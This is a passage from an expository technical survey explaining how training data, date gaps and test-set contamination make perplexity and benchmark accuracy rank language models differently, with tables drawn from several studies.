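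In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found examples of style tokens that raise loss. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web pages, text written by another language model, and mixtures of the two. They measured loss on WikiText-103 (a larger relative of WikiText-2) and 14 kinds of English text from the Pile. Tokens that were common in the test text but rare or missing in a model's training text had high losses. These included the Danish word "hvor" and the token for two line breaks in a row, which a model would not predict better by knowing more science.

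Training text can also lower loss for reasons other than its similarity to the test text. Of the training sets that Kang and colleagues compared, unfiltered web text had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text. Even so, at larger data budgets, models reached a given loss sooner when a third of their training text was web pages rewritten by a language model. This may be because cleaner text is easier to learn from.

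The penalty for mismatch should also depend on how much of the relevant kind of text a model has seen. A model trained on a broad mixture can often identify a forum post or an encyclopedia article from a few sentences and adjust its predictions, but a model that has hardly ever seen a forum post cannot adjust to one in this way.

### Wikipedia perplexity and factual accuracy

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay et al., 2023) measured perplexity and knowledge of facts on the same Wikipedia articles. Its method, FACTOR, takes a true sentence from an article and has another language model write false versions of it, changing a detail such as a name or a date. The model under test reads the article up to that sentence and answers correctly if it gives the true version a higher average log-probability per token than each of three false ones. The four versions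 differ by only a few words, so knowing Wikipedia's style helps little in choosing between them.

The Wikipedia version of the test has 2,994 questions. Muhlgay and colleagues measured perplexity on 300 of the articles behind those questions. Across models with 110 million to 66 billion parameters, lower perplexity generally went with higher accuracy, but two pairs stood out:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Factual accuracy |
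|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 7.6 | 57.7% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2.7 billion | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 2.7 billion | 10.1 | 46.6% |

GPT-J-6B has a slightly lower perplexity than OPT-66B but is 4.2 points less accurate. That gap is too large to be chance, because its standard error would be only about 1.3 points even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

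The result also held when the models wrote freely. Muhlgay and colleagues had both models continue passages from the articles, then checked by hand whether each continuation got the relevant fact right. Among continuations that addressed the fact, 38.8% of OPT-66B's were true, against 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's.

The content of its training data probably helped GPT-J match the perplexity of an OPT model eleven times its size. GPT-J trained on the Pile, a collection that includes Wikipedia, and the test articles came from the Pile's validation set. OPT trained on parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia, and on other sources such as news stories and Reddit conversations. Wikipedia-like text therefore probably made up a larger share of GPT-J's training data.

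These two models differ so much in size that comparing them can't separate the effect of data from the effect of size. A larger model can store more facts, whatever it trains on. The two 2.7-billion-parameter models, GPT-Neo and OPT, are a cleaner comparison. GPT-Neo, which also trained on the Pile, has 11% lower perplexity than OPT but is no more accurate, as we'd expect if most of its perplexity lead came from style tokens.

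Training data affected factual accuracy too. The GPT-Neo family, in which Muhlgay and colleagues include GPT-J, did better overall on the Wikipedia questions. Its 20-billion-parameter model had the highest score of any model, 58.0%. The OPT family did better on a version of the test made from news articles. Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that the families' training sources suited different subjects.

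### One curve for each training set

Comparing models of equal size that trained on different text removes the confusion between size and data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another text or on a set of benchmark answers. The points for models trained on the same data fell along a curve:

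L_task ≈ K · (L_corpus − E_corpus)^κ + E_task

Here L_corpus is the loss on ordinary text, and L_task is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. E_corpus and E_task are the lowest losses that training on this data could achieve on each, and K and κ are constants fitted to the points. As with Gadre and colleagues' curve, the two measures rank models on the same curve in the same order, but can rank models on different curves in opposite orders.

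Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see what moves a model to a different curve. Changing the training data had a large effect. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually had a small effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

The listed losses are for three models that differ only in training data. Each is a 421-million-parameter version of Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and the version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted text.

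| Training data | Loss on C4 | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Mean loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | about 3.7 | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.70 |

Each model has the lowest loss on the kind of text it trained on. On C4, the C4-trained model has a perplexity of 24 and the FineWeb-Edu model has one of 39, but the FineWeb-Edu model has the lower loss on the benchmark answers. The architecture makes much less difference than the training data. Llama models of about the same size, trained on the same three sets, have benchmark losses within 0.16 of the Mamba models'.

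These benchmark figures are losses on the correct answers, not accuracies, so they include the format term that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe, which doesn't affect accuracy. The exam benchmark MMLU is an extreme case, with a loss of 5.04 for the C4 model and 2.14 for the FineWeb-Edu model. Evaluators usually score MMLU by the letter of the chosen option, and a model that gave the four letters equal probability would have a loss of 1.39. The C4 model therefore probably assigned little probability to any of the letters. Without MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model still has the lower loss, but by a smaller margin (4.32 against 4.68). The models are very small, and at least one of them never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge.

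The C4 model had the lowest loss of the three on two benchmarks, HellaSwag (2.94, against 3.01 for the FineWeb-Edu model) and PIQA (3.73, against 3.94).

### Word frequencies and benchmark accuracy

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found the same two exceptions with larger models and with accuracy instead of loss. They trained transformers from scratch on C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM (another filtered web corpus) and OpenWebText (an older, lower-quality one), changing only the corpus at each model size. The models had about 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters and trained on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens, respectively. OpenWebText is small, so they used it only for the smallest model size.

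To measure how closely a corpus resembles a benchmark, they compared how often each word occurs in the two. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the corresponding share in the corpus, their measure is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Unigram cross-entropy is like a language model's loss on a benchmark, except that it is calculated only from how common each word is in the training corpus, ignoring context. A lower value means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 11.19 bits for FineWeb-Edu and 11.65 for C4. The 0.46-bit gap means that the words in these questions are, on average, about 1.4 times as common in FineWeb-Edu as in C4.

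The table gives results for the 3.36-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Cross-entropy, C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Accuracy, C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.04 | 11.06 | 11.21 | 49.0% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| PIQA | 11.39 | 11.49 | 11.62 | 76.3% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| SWAG | 11.24 | 11.10 | 11.41 | 50.9% | 52.8% | 49.4% |
| Social IQA | 11.32 | 11.16 | 11.62 | 42.3% | 42.7% | 42.0% |
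| ARC-Easy | 11.65 | 11.55 | 11.19 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 73.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.47 | 11.38 | 11.08 | 26.8% | 34.8% | 38.8% |
| SciQ | 12.03 | 11.86 | 11.47 | 83.9% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 11.74 | 11.65 | 11.54 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 33.0% |

On every benchmark in the study, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy produced the most accurate model and the one with the highest produced the least accurate. These benchmarks included MMLU and LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The four corpora contain almost all the words in the benchmarks, so the difference lies in how often the words occur.

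The ten benchmarks provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the corpora rank in only three different orders across them. FineWeb-Edu leads on the five knowledge tests, C4 on HellaSwag and PIQA, and DCLM on the other three. Some of the gaps are also tiny. C4 leads DCLM by only about half a point on HellaSwag and by less on PIQA, but it led on both at all three model sizes, so its lead is probably real.

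Kim and colleagues did not measure perplexity on C4. If their models behaved like those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the model trained on C4 would have had the lowest. A ranking by C4 perplexity would then agree with accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, but not on ARC-Easy, where the C4-trained model scored 13 points below the one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

These results also suggest that accuracy, like perplexity, partly measures familiarity, because accuracy is higher when the benchmark resembles the training text. The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders when the test corpus resembles one model's training data and the benchmark resembles the other's. Judged by HellaSwag alone, C4 would be the best training set of the three.

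### Does the resemblance cause the accuracy?

Kim and colleagues describe the relation between corpora and scores as an association, because the corpora also differ in genre and in how their makers selected the pages. So they ran a second experiment within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how the cross-entropy against a target set of seven benchmarks would change if they removed it. They ranked the documents by this change and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or from the whole corpus.

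On DCLM, average accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose each time the share of data kept was reduced. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.997 with cross-entropy and rose about 14 points for each bit that cross-entropy fell. Accuracy on four other benchmarks had no such trend. On FineWeb-Edu, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose from 59.1% with a random sample to 61.9% with the top 20%, a gain of about 8 points per bit.

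This is much better evidence of a causal effect than the comparison between corpora, since the source, the model and the number of training tokens stayed the same. It still doesn't isolate word frequency, because the filter also selects for subject and style. A document that uses the words of a science test is probably about science and may well be written in a similar way. The researchers also supplied the filter with the benchmarks' own words, so they treat the gains as an upper bound on the effect.

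Kim and colleagues also checked whether the corpora contained the benchmark questions, which would raise accuracy for a different reason. They searched samples of up to a million documents from each corpus for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any corpus. The other three, BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, each had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu (11.3%, 4.9% and 1.4% of items). Kim and colleagues can't rule out that overlap helped FineWeb-Edu's models on SciQ and MMLU. Overlap does not explain the filtering result, because 3.4 of the original 4.1 points of improvement remained when they removed the matching documents from DCLM and repeated the selection and training.

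Word frequencies did not predict how the corpora ranked on tests of grammar, arithmetic or physical common sense in other languages. Because the measure ignores word order, a corpus that states a fact correctly can score the same as one that merely uses the same words.

### Web domains whose loss predicts a benchmark

If resemblance matters, a model's loss on some websites should predict its score on a given benchmark better than its loss on others. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such websites in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*. They measured the bits per byte of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 web domains and, for each domain, compared these losses with the models' benchmark scores.

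They start by assuming that a model's error on a benchmark rises with a weighted sum of its losses on different domains, with weights that depend on the benchmark. Loss on C4 is also a weighted sum, but its weights depend on how common each kind of page is in C4, so the two sums can rank models differently. In the earlier example, the test corpus gave style a weight of 70% and knowledge 30%, and model A ranked ahead of model B. For a benchmark with weights of 20% and 80%, A's sum would be 2.80 and B's 2.54, so B would rank ahead.

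Thrush and colleagues estimate a domain's weight by ranking the models by their loss on it and comparing every pair. They add the distance between the two models' ranks if the more accurate model has the lower loss, and subtract it otherwise. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the average over all pairs can't be much more than a third, even if the losses rank the models exactly by accuracy, because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart.

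Their figures for domains in a pool of unfiltered web text, measured against an average of 22 benchmarks, ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. If these figures are on the scale just described, loss on the best domains ranked the models almost exactly as the benchmarks did, while loss on the worst was almost unrelated to the benchmark ranking. In a second pool, which other researchers had already filtered for quality, the figures ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33, and nearly all were above 0.29, so the choice of domain within that pool hardly mattered.

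Thrush and colleagues also trained new models on the domains with the highest correlations. Their first experiments used 160-million-parameter models and eight target benchmarks, including versions of LAMBADA in French, German, Italian and Spanish. A model trained on domains chosen for one benchmark typically did best on that benchmark, so the useful domains differ between benchmarks. Their method beat random selection on average, and with unfiltered text the advantage grew as model size increased to 1.4 billion parameters. It gave no benefit on the pre-filtered pool, as the narrow range of correlations there would suggest.

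Finally, they used the losses to predict how held-out models would rank on the benchmarks. The predictions were good even for models with unusual architectures or sizes. Many of the worst predictions were for models with unusual training data, such as computer code, text in several languages or the output of GPT-4. The predictions were also poor for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on text written by other language models.

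### Curated and synthetic training text

Phi-1.5 is a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data contained no general web pages. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), its zero-shot accuracy was comparable to that of the other models compared, including the much larger Llama-7B. A version also trained on filtered web pages performed about as well as models five times its size.

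A model trained largely on textbook-style text, as Phi was, should do badly on a perplexity test made of web pages. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on such text, generated by a 7-billion-parameter model, had notably higher loss on ordinary text than models trained on web pages. They did not measure accuracy, and their textbooks were not those used for Phi, so this is only indirect evidence that perplexity and accuracy would rank such models in opposite orders.

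Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, measured both perplexity and task accuracy. They had a language model rewrite pages from C4, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the original pages, the question-and-answer rewrites, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Training text | Mean accuracy, eight general benchmarks | Mean accuracy, five specialised benchmarks |
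|---|---|---|
| C4 pages | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| C4 pages and rewrites | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Rewrites only | 49.4% | 45.0% |

Adding rewrites to the C4 training data raised perplexity on held-out C4 pages by less than 1. The model trained on C4 alone therefore ranks higher by perplexity on C4, although the model trained on the mixture has higher task accuracy. On the Pile, the mixture gave the lower average perplexity. Maini and colleagues call a comparison on C4 unfair because the model trained on C4 alone had minimized its loss on that kind of text, and the other on a mixture.

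The models trained only on rewrites illustrate the effect of style tokens. They had much higher perplexity on many parts of the Pile than models whose training data included real pages, but they lost little or no accuracy on questions. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the cleanness of the rewrites, which have few special characters and a regular structure, unlike the forum posts and old books in the Pile. The benchmark questions are also clean and well written, so a model that has never seen messy text is at little disadvantage on them.

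Some of the gain in accuracy also comes from style, because the rewrites, like the benchmarks, are in question-and-answer form. About 40% of the gain across the eight general benchmarks comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model had corrected some of these misconceptions. On HellaSwag, the mixture did slightly worse than C4 alone (46.2% against 46.5%), which fits the finding that C4 resembles HellaSwag unusually closely.

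Removing text can have a similar effect to adding it. *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* (2024) scored the documents in OpenWebText for quality and trained small models after discarding the worst of them. For most models, average accuracy over 14 tasks was highest with about 40% of the data discarded, but perplexity on the validation text got steadily worse as more was discarded. Choosing among these models by perplexity would therefore have favored training on all the data, which usually gave lower accuracy. Having less text to learn from may explain part of the rise in perplexity, but it should have lowered accuracy as well.

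A higher loss on web text can still reflect a real weakness. While developing a later model, Phi-4, Microsoft's researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web pages. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), models trained only on synthetic data did worse on knowledge-heavy benchmarks and made up more false information. Web pages contain many obscure facts that a textbook leaves out. A model that predicts web pages badly may lack some of those facts as well as familiarity with the style, and a single perplexity figure can't distinguish between these causes.

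## Training data and test corpora from different years

A model's training text can also differ in content from a test corpus because the two date from different times. WikiText-2 appeared in 2016, and C4 comes from an April 2019 web crawl. Both corpora stay fixed while each generation of models trains on later text, so the gap keeps growing.

### How a frozen corpus ages

Names and facts go out of date first. A C4 page about British politics is likely to mention Prime Minister Theresa May, a name that often follows that title in training text ending in 2019. Other names follow the title more often in later text, so a model trained mostly on later text gives "Theresa" a lower probability unless the rest of the page reveals the date.

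The form of web pages changes too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three training collections made from Common Crawl, with pages from 2013 to as late as 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. Some of this change came from the crawler rather than the people writing the pages. In 2017 Common Crawl began collecting pages linked from the million most popular sites, and the number of websites in each collection doubled or tripled. By one measure of meaning, the drift within a single collection was about half the distance between two different collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, in 2013.

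Wikipedia articles also change, so a model may have learned a later version than the one in WikiText-2. *TiC-LM* (2025) tests for this with Wikipedia versions from 2014 to 2024. It separates facts that changed between versions from facts that didn't, and scores only the proper nouns, because most of the words in an edited article stay the same.

### AI-written pages

C4 contains essentially no text written by modern language models, but recent crawls contain a lot. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They used crawls from before 2022, when almost nothing was AI-written, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. After correcting for these errors, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.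 The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

This should make recent crawls less like C4, but the effect on perplexity may be small. Suppose an ideal model assigns a 24% probability to a document being AI-written and predicts each kind of text as well as a specialist would. Its total loss on a human-written page is at most ln(1/0.76), or 0.27 nats, higher than that of a specialist in human writing. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0003 nats per token. Real models have a limited training budget, so the larger effect is probably that they train on less human writing. Developers also filter crawls before training, which may raise or lower the share of AI text.

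AI writing can't be the main cause of the drift that Thomas and colleagues measured, because most of the trends began well before 2022. The researchers suggest that AI writing may have sped up the changes in recent years.

### How perplexity rises with the gap

The classic experiment is *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which trained models with 287 million parameters on news articles or scientific abstracts. The "stale" models trained on text up to September 2017. The control models trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. The paper then measured the per-word perplexity of both on the same articles from 2018 and 2019, which neither had seen.

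| Test text | Control model | Stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews (a larger news collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap between the models widened as the test articles got newer. On WMT, perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns, such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi", and on numbers. It rose more slowly on common nouns, but these are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Perplexity also rose faster on articles about politics and sport than on articles about lifestyle.

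Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". The stale model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. When such a word first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word, and 2,719 if it was not. A short context at test time therefore makes a date gap look worse.

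A stale model with 448 million parameters had about 5.5% lower perplexity than the smaller stale model, but its disadvantage from older training data grew at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model had overtaken it on both news collections.

These experiments test old models on new text, whereas a fixed corpus tests new models on old text. Thomas and colleagues measured both directions. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, using 8.2 billion tokens, and tested it on every year. Because some years' text is harder to predict than others', they report excess loss:

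ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years in both directions, but faster when the test text was newer than the training text. This makes sense because training text cannot cover events that happened after it was collected, while a later crawl still contains many old pages. Lazaridou and colleagues' percentages therefore probably overstate the penalty for a new model tested on C4 or WikiText-2.

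### Effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a cutoff date for their training data, but a model can match older text better than text from that date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the date of the version that a model matches best its effective cutoff, and they estimate it from perplexity:

1. They collected the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023.
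2. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
3. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff.

For three model families trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For RedPajama, it was lowest in mid-2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, which keep picking up old copies of articles on other sites. Deduplication software missed many of these because the copies differed slightly, sometimes only in white space.

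The Pile result was sharp partly because the Pile contains its copy of Wikipedia three times. A Pythia model trained on the Pile without duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had their lowest perplexity at the same point, so model size made no difference.

A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to its distance in time from a fixed corpus. A model released in 2023 can do best on Wikipedia text from 2019, the year of the C4 crawl. Because the third step rescales the curves, they don't show how much a model's perplexity rises on a version from the wrong year. Cheng and colleagues rescaled because they don't consider raw perplexities comparable across unrelated models.

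More recent work finds similar discrepancies. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with its own estimates. Google gives a cutoff of August 2024 for Gemma 3 27B, while the benchmark places boundaries at February 2023 and May 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeats the Wikipedia test on five more models. It also asks several OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, and finds that the recency of their answers does not cleanly match the models' cutoff, around 2023.

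### Date gaps and task scores

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether the age of training data affects task performance as well as perplexity. They rebuilt C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then tested the models on five tasks using news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, with training and test examples sorted by year. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, and the correlation between the gap and the loss of performance was 0.61. Scores fell whether the test data was older or newer than the pretraining data, but more steeply when it was newer.

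Longpre and colleagues trained every model further on each task before scoring it, so the figures may not carry over to zero-shot benchmarks. The further training also makes the result more striking, since even task examples from the right year didn't remove the effect.

With a 20-million-parameter model, performance fell by only 0.08 points per year of mismatch, and the correlation almost disappeared. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn subtle differences between years. Lazaridou and colleagues found no effect of size, but their larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the smaller one, compared with 75 times in Longpre and colleagues' study, and they measured perplexity.

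Some tasks hardly depend on the date of the training data. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave models a news article from 2009 and asked questions about it, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained on data up to the end of 2009. When they asked who held a government post in 2019, without supplying any text, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. *TiEBe* (2025) found that accuracy on questions about world events was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, roughly where the models' training data ended. Newer training data may therefore hurt accuracy on established facts less than it hurts perplexity on old web pages.

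### Whether date gaps reverse the order of two models

Perplexity is known to rise when the training data and test corpus come from different years. This changes the order of two models only if perplexity rises more for the better model than for the other, and the difference is larger than the better model's lead.

The increases in loss in Lazaridou and colleagues' table are 0.06 to 0.15 nats per word, or roughly 0.016 to 0.039 bits per character if a word takes up about 5.5 characters, including the space. On the line through Huang and colleagues' 19 models, that difference corresponds to roughly 2 to 5 points of accuracy. It could reverse the order of two models of similar quality, but not of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, which are 0.085 bits per character apart. The penalty is probably smaller for new models on old text, so fewer pairs of models would be at risk.

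Both direct observations of a change in model ranking compare perplexity with perplexity, not with task accuracy. In the first, the small, up-to-date model overtook the larger, outdated one in 2019. In the second, Thomas and colleagues trained pairs of models on FineWeb, a collection of web text. One model in each pair trained on all the text up to some year, and the other on only the last five years of it. They then checked whether perplexity on text from an earlier year could predict which model would have lower perplexity on the following year's text. Across FineWeb and two collections of scientific text, perplexity on text from the most recent year predicted the better model 97% of the time. On FineWeb, perplexity on five-year-old text did so 51% of the time, no better than chance. On the scientific text, the age of the test text made little difference.

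The FineWeb result is the best evidence that an old web corpus can misrank models, and C4 is now more than seven years old. But reversals are especially likely in the FineWeb comparison because the models in each pair differ mainly in how much old text they trained on. Models from different developers usually differ in many other ways, so their order may be more stable.

There is less evidence that date gaps cause reversals between perplexity and accuracy. None of these studies ranked the same models both by perplexity on an old corpus and by zero-shot accuracy. Longpre and colleagues' four versions of C4 would be ideal for this test, but the paper compares scores after further training on each task. Their figure of 0.41 points a year implies a difference of about 1.2 points between the 2019 and 2022 versions, which is too small for a 1,000-question benchmark to confirm. Date gaps could plausibly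 cause reversals among closely matched models, but nobody has shown how many they cause.

Accuracy rankings also change with the date of the test. Thomas and colleagues asked 19 models to sort scientific papers from 2007 to 2022 into 172 subject categories using only their titles. They then tried to predict the best model in each of 11 years from average accuracy over all earlier years. The average always favored Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on was the best model in 10 of the 11 years. Training cutoffs can't explain this, because both models came out after 2022. An old benchmark can therefore misrank models for current use, even if it measures accuracy instead of perplexity.

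### When newer text favours the newer model

On recent test text, a newer model may have a lower loss simply because its training data cover the period, even if it is no better at anything else. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on newly published text and on predicting events, and found that stronger models started ahead but declined faster on later material. An older, stronger model could therefore lose its lead on new text to a weaker model with more recent training data.

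*HALLMARK* (2026) shows a similar effect on a task where models had to decide whether a reference to a scientific paper was real or invented. Most models wrongly flagged far more real papers as invented when the papers were from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two newer Anthropic models whose training data probably extend past August 2025, had no such rise. The comparison is between each model's own errors on recent and older papers, so a general difference in ability is unlikely to explain the rise.

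The same question applies to the losses OpenAI published in 2026 for 13 of its base models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the test code is recent, the early models had to predict software libraries and coding habits that didn't exist when they were trained, and some of the later models' lead comes from their newer training data. Newer data would mostly stop lowering the loss once it reached the date of the code, so it could produce a sudden drop but not a steady fall over many years.

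## Test text that was in the training data

C4, WikiText-2 and most benchmarks have been free to download for years, so copies of them can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination.

If the training data contain text from the perplexity corpus, the model can recall some of that text instead of predicting it. Its perplexity falls but it gets no better at answering questions, so perplexity ranks it too high. If the training data contain benchmark questions, the model can recall the answers. Its accuracy rises, so accuracy ranks it too high, while its perplexity stays about the same because the questions aren't in the web corpus.

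### How much memorized text it takes

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 nats per token on C4, which is a perplexity of 11.0. Now suppose it has memorized 5% of the test tokens and has a loss of only 0.1 on those. Its average loss is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.285

and its perplexity is 9.8, or 11% lower. On Taylor and McCoy's line, a clean model would need about 1.5 times as many parameters to get the same improvement. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the fall in loss is about 0.037 bits per byte, which corresponds to about 5 points of accuracy on the line through Huang and colleagues' models. The memorized text could therefore put this model ahead of many models that answer more questions correctly.

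Models don't usually memorize a text well after seeing it once. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, trained pairs of models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding 82 audiobook texts to the training data of one model in each pair. In one pair, the model that had seen the books had a perplexity per word of 123.84 on test sentences from them, only 2% lower than the other model's 126.34. Seeing the books twice lowered perplexity by 4.7 instead of 2.5. Training on other books from the same collection lowered it by only 0.6, so most of the effect came from seeing the test sentences themselves. The effect was largest in the largest model, and adding more training data didn't reduce it.

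A small gain can still matter if it applies to the whole test corpus. The table starts from the same model with a perplexity of 11.0.

| Share of test tokens in the training data | Perplexity if the loss on them is 0.1 | Perplexity if the loss on them is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 10.0 |

Memorizing 5% of the corpus almost perfectly has about the same effect as being slightly familiar with all of it.

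Tseng and colleagues also built speech recognizers from their models. Recognizers built from contaminated 6.9-billion-parameter models usually gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities than those built from clean models did, but their error rates differed little. This fits the claim that overlap improves perplexity much more than task performance.

### Duplicates between C4's training and validation sets

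In 2021, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues measured how much validation text from four common datasets also appeared in the same datasets' training sets (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). They looked for near-duplicates of whole examples and for exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

| Dataset | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens in an exact match |
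|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.72% | 0.67% |

C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but many of the remaining duplicates were computer-generated pages that differed only in a few names or dates, such as advertisements for flights between different cities. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

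Lee and colleagues then measured the perplexity of existing models on duplicated and unique validation examples:

| Model | Test text | All examples | Duplicated | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

The duplicates lowered overall perplexity, compared with unique text, by 2% for the smaller GROVER model, 3% for the larger one, and about 8% for Transformer-XL.

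These gaps could exaggerate the effect of memorization, because duplicated text may be easier to predict anyway. Tseng and colleagues found this problem with the Pythia models. Leaked sentences had slightly lower perplexity than other sentences, but they also had lower perplexity under simple word-sequence models trained on neither group.

Lee and colleagues' training experiment avoids the problem. They trained models on C4 with and without its duplicates and tested them on the same validation examples. The models trained without duplicates had significantly higher perplexity on the duplicated examples, so repetition had helped the model trained on the original C4. On the unique examples, and on the C4 validation set as a whole, the smaller models all had similar perplexity. An overlap of 4.6% of examples therefore had little effect on the usually reported C4 figure, far less than the 11%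 in the example with memorized tokens.

That result covers only models trained on C4. C4's validation pages are held out from its training set, but not from other collections made from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb, for example, draws on every crawl up to June 2023, including the April 2019 crawl that supplied C4, so a model's training data may include some of C4's validation pages in full if it was trained on RefinedWeb.

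### Wikipedia in the training data

WikiText-2 is more likely than C4 to have been in a model's training data because most developers train on Wikipedia. OpenAI had planned to test GPT-3 on the four Wikipedia-based corpora in the results table of the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*: WikiText-2, WikiText-103, enwik8 and text8. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that GPT-3's training data contained almost all of this text. OpenAI couldn't extract a reliable clean subset, so it left out the results and used the Penn Treebank, which was old enough to be unaffected.

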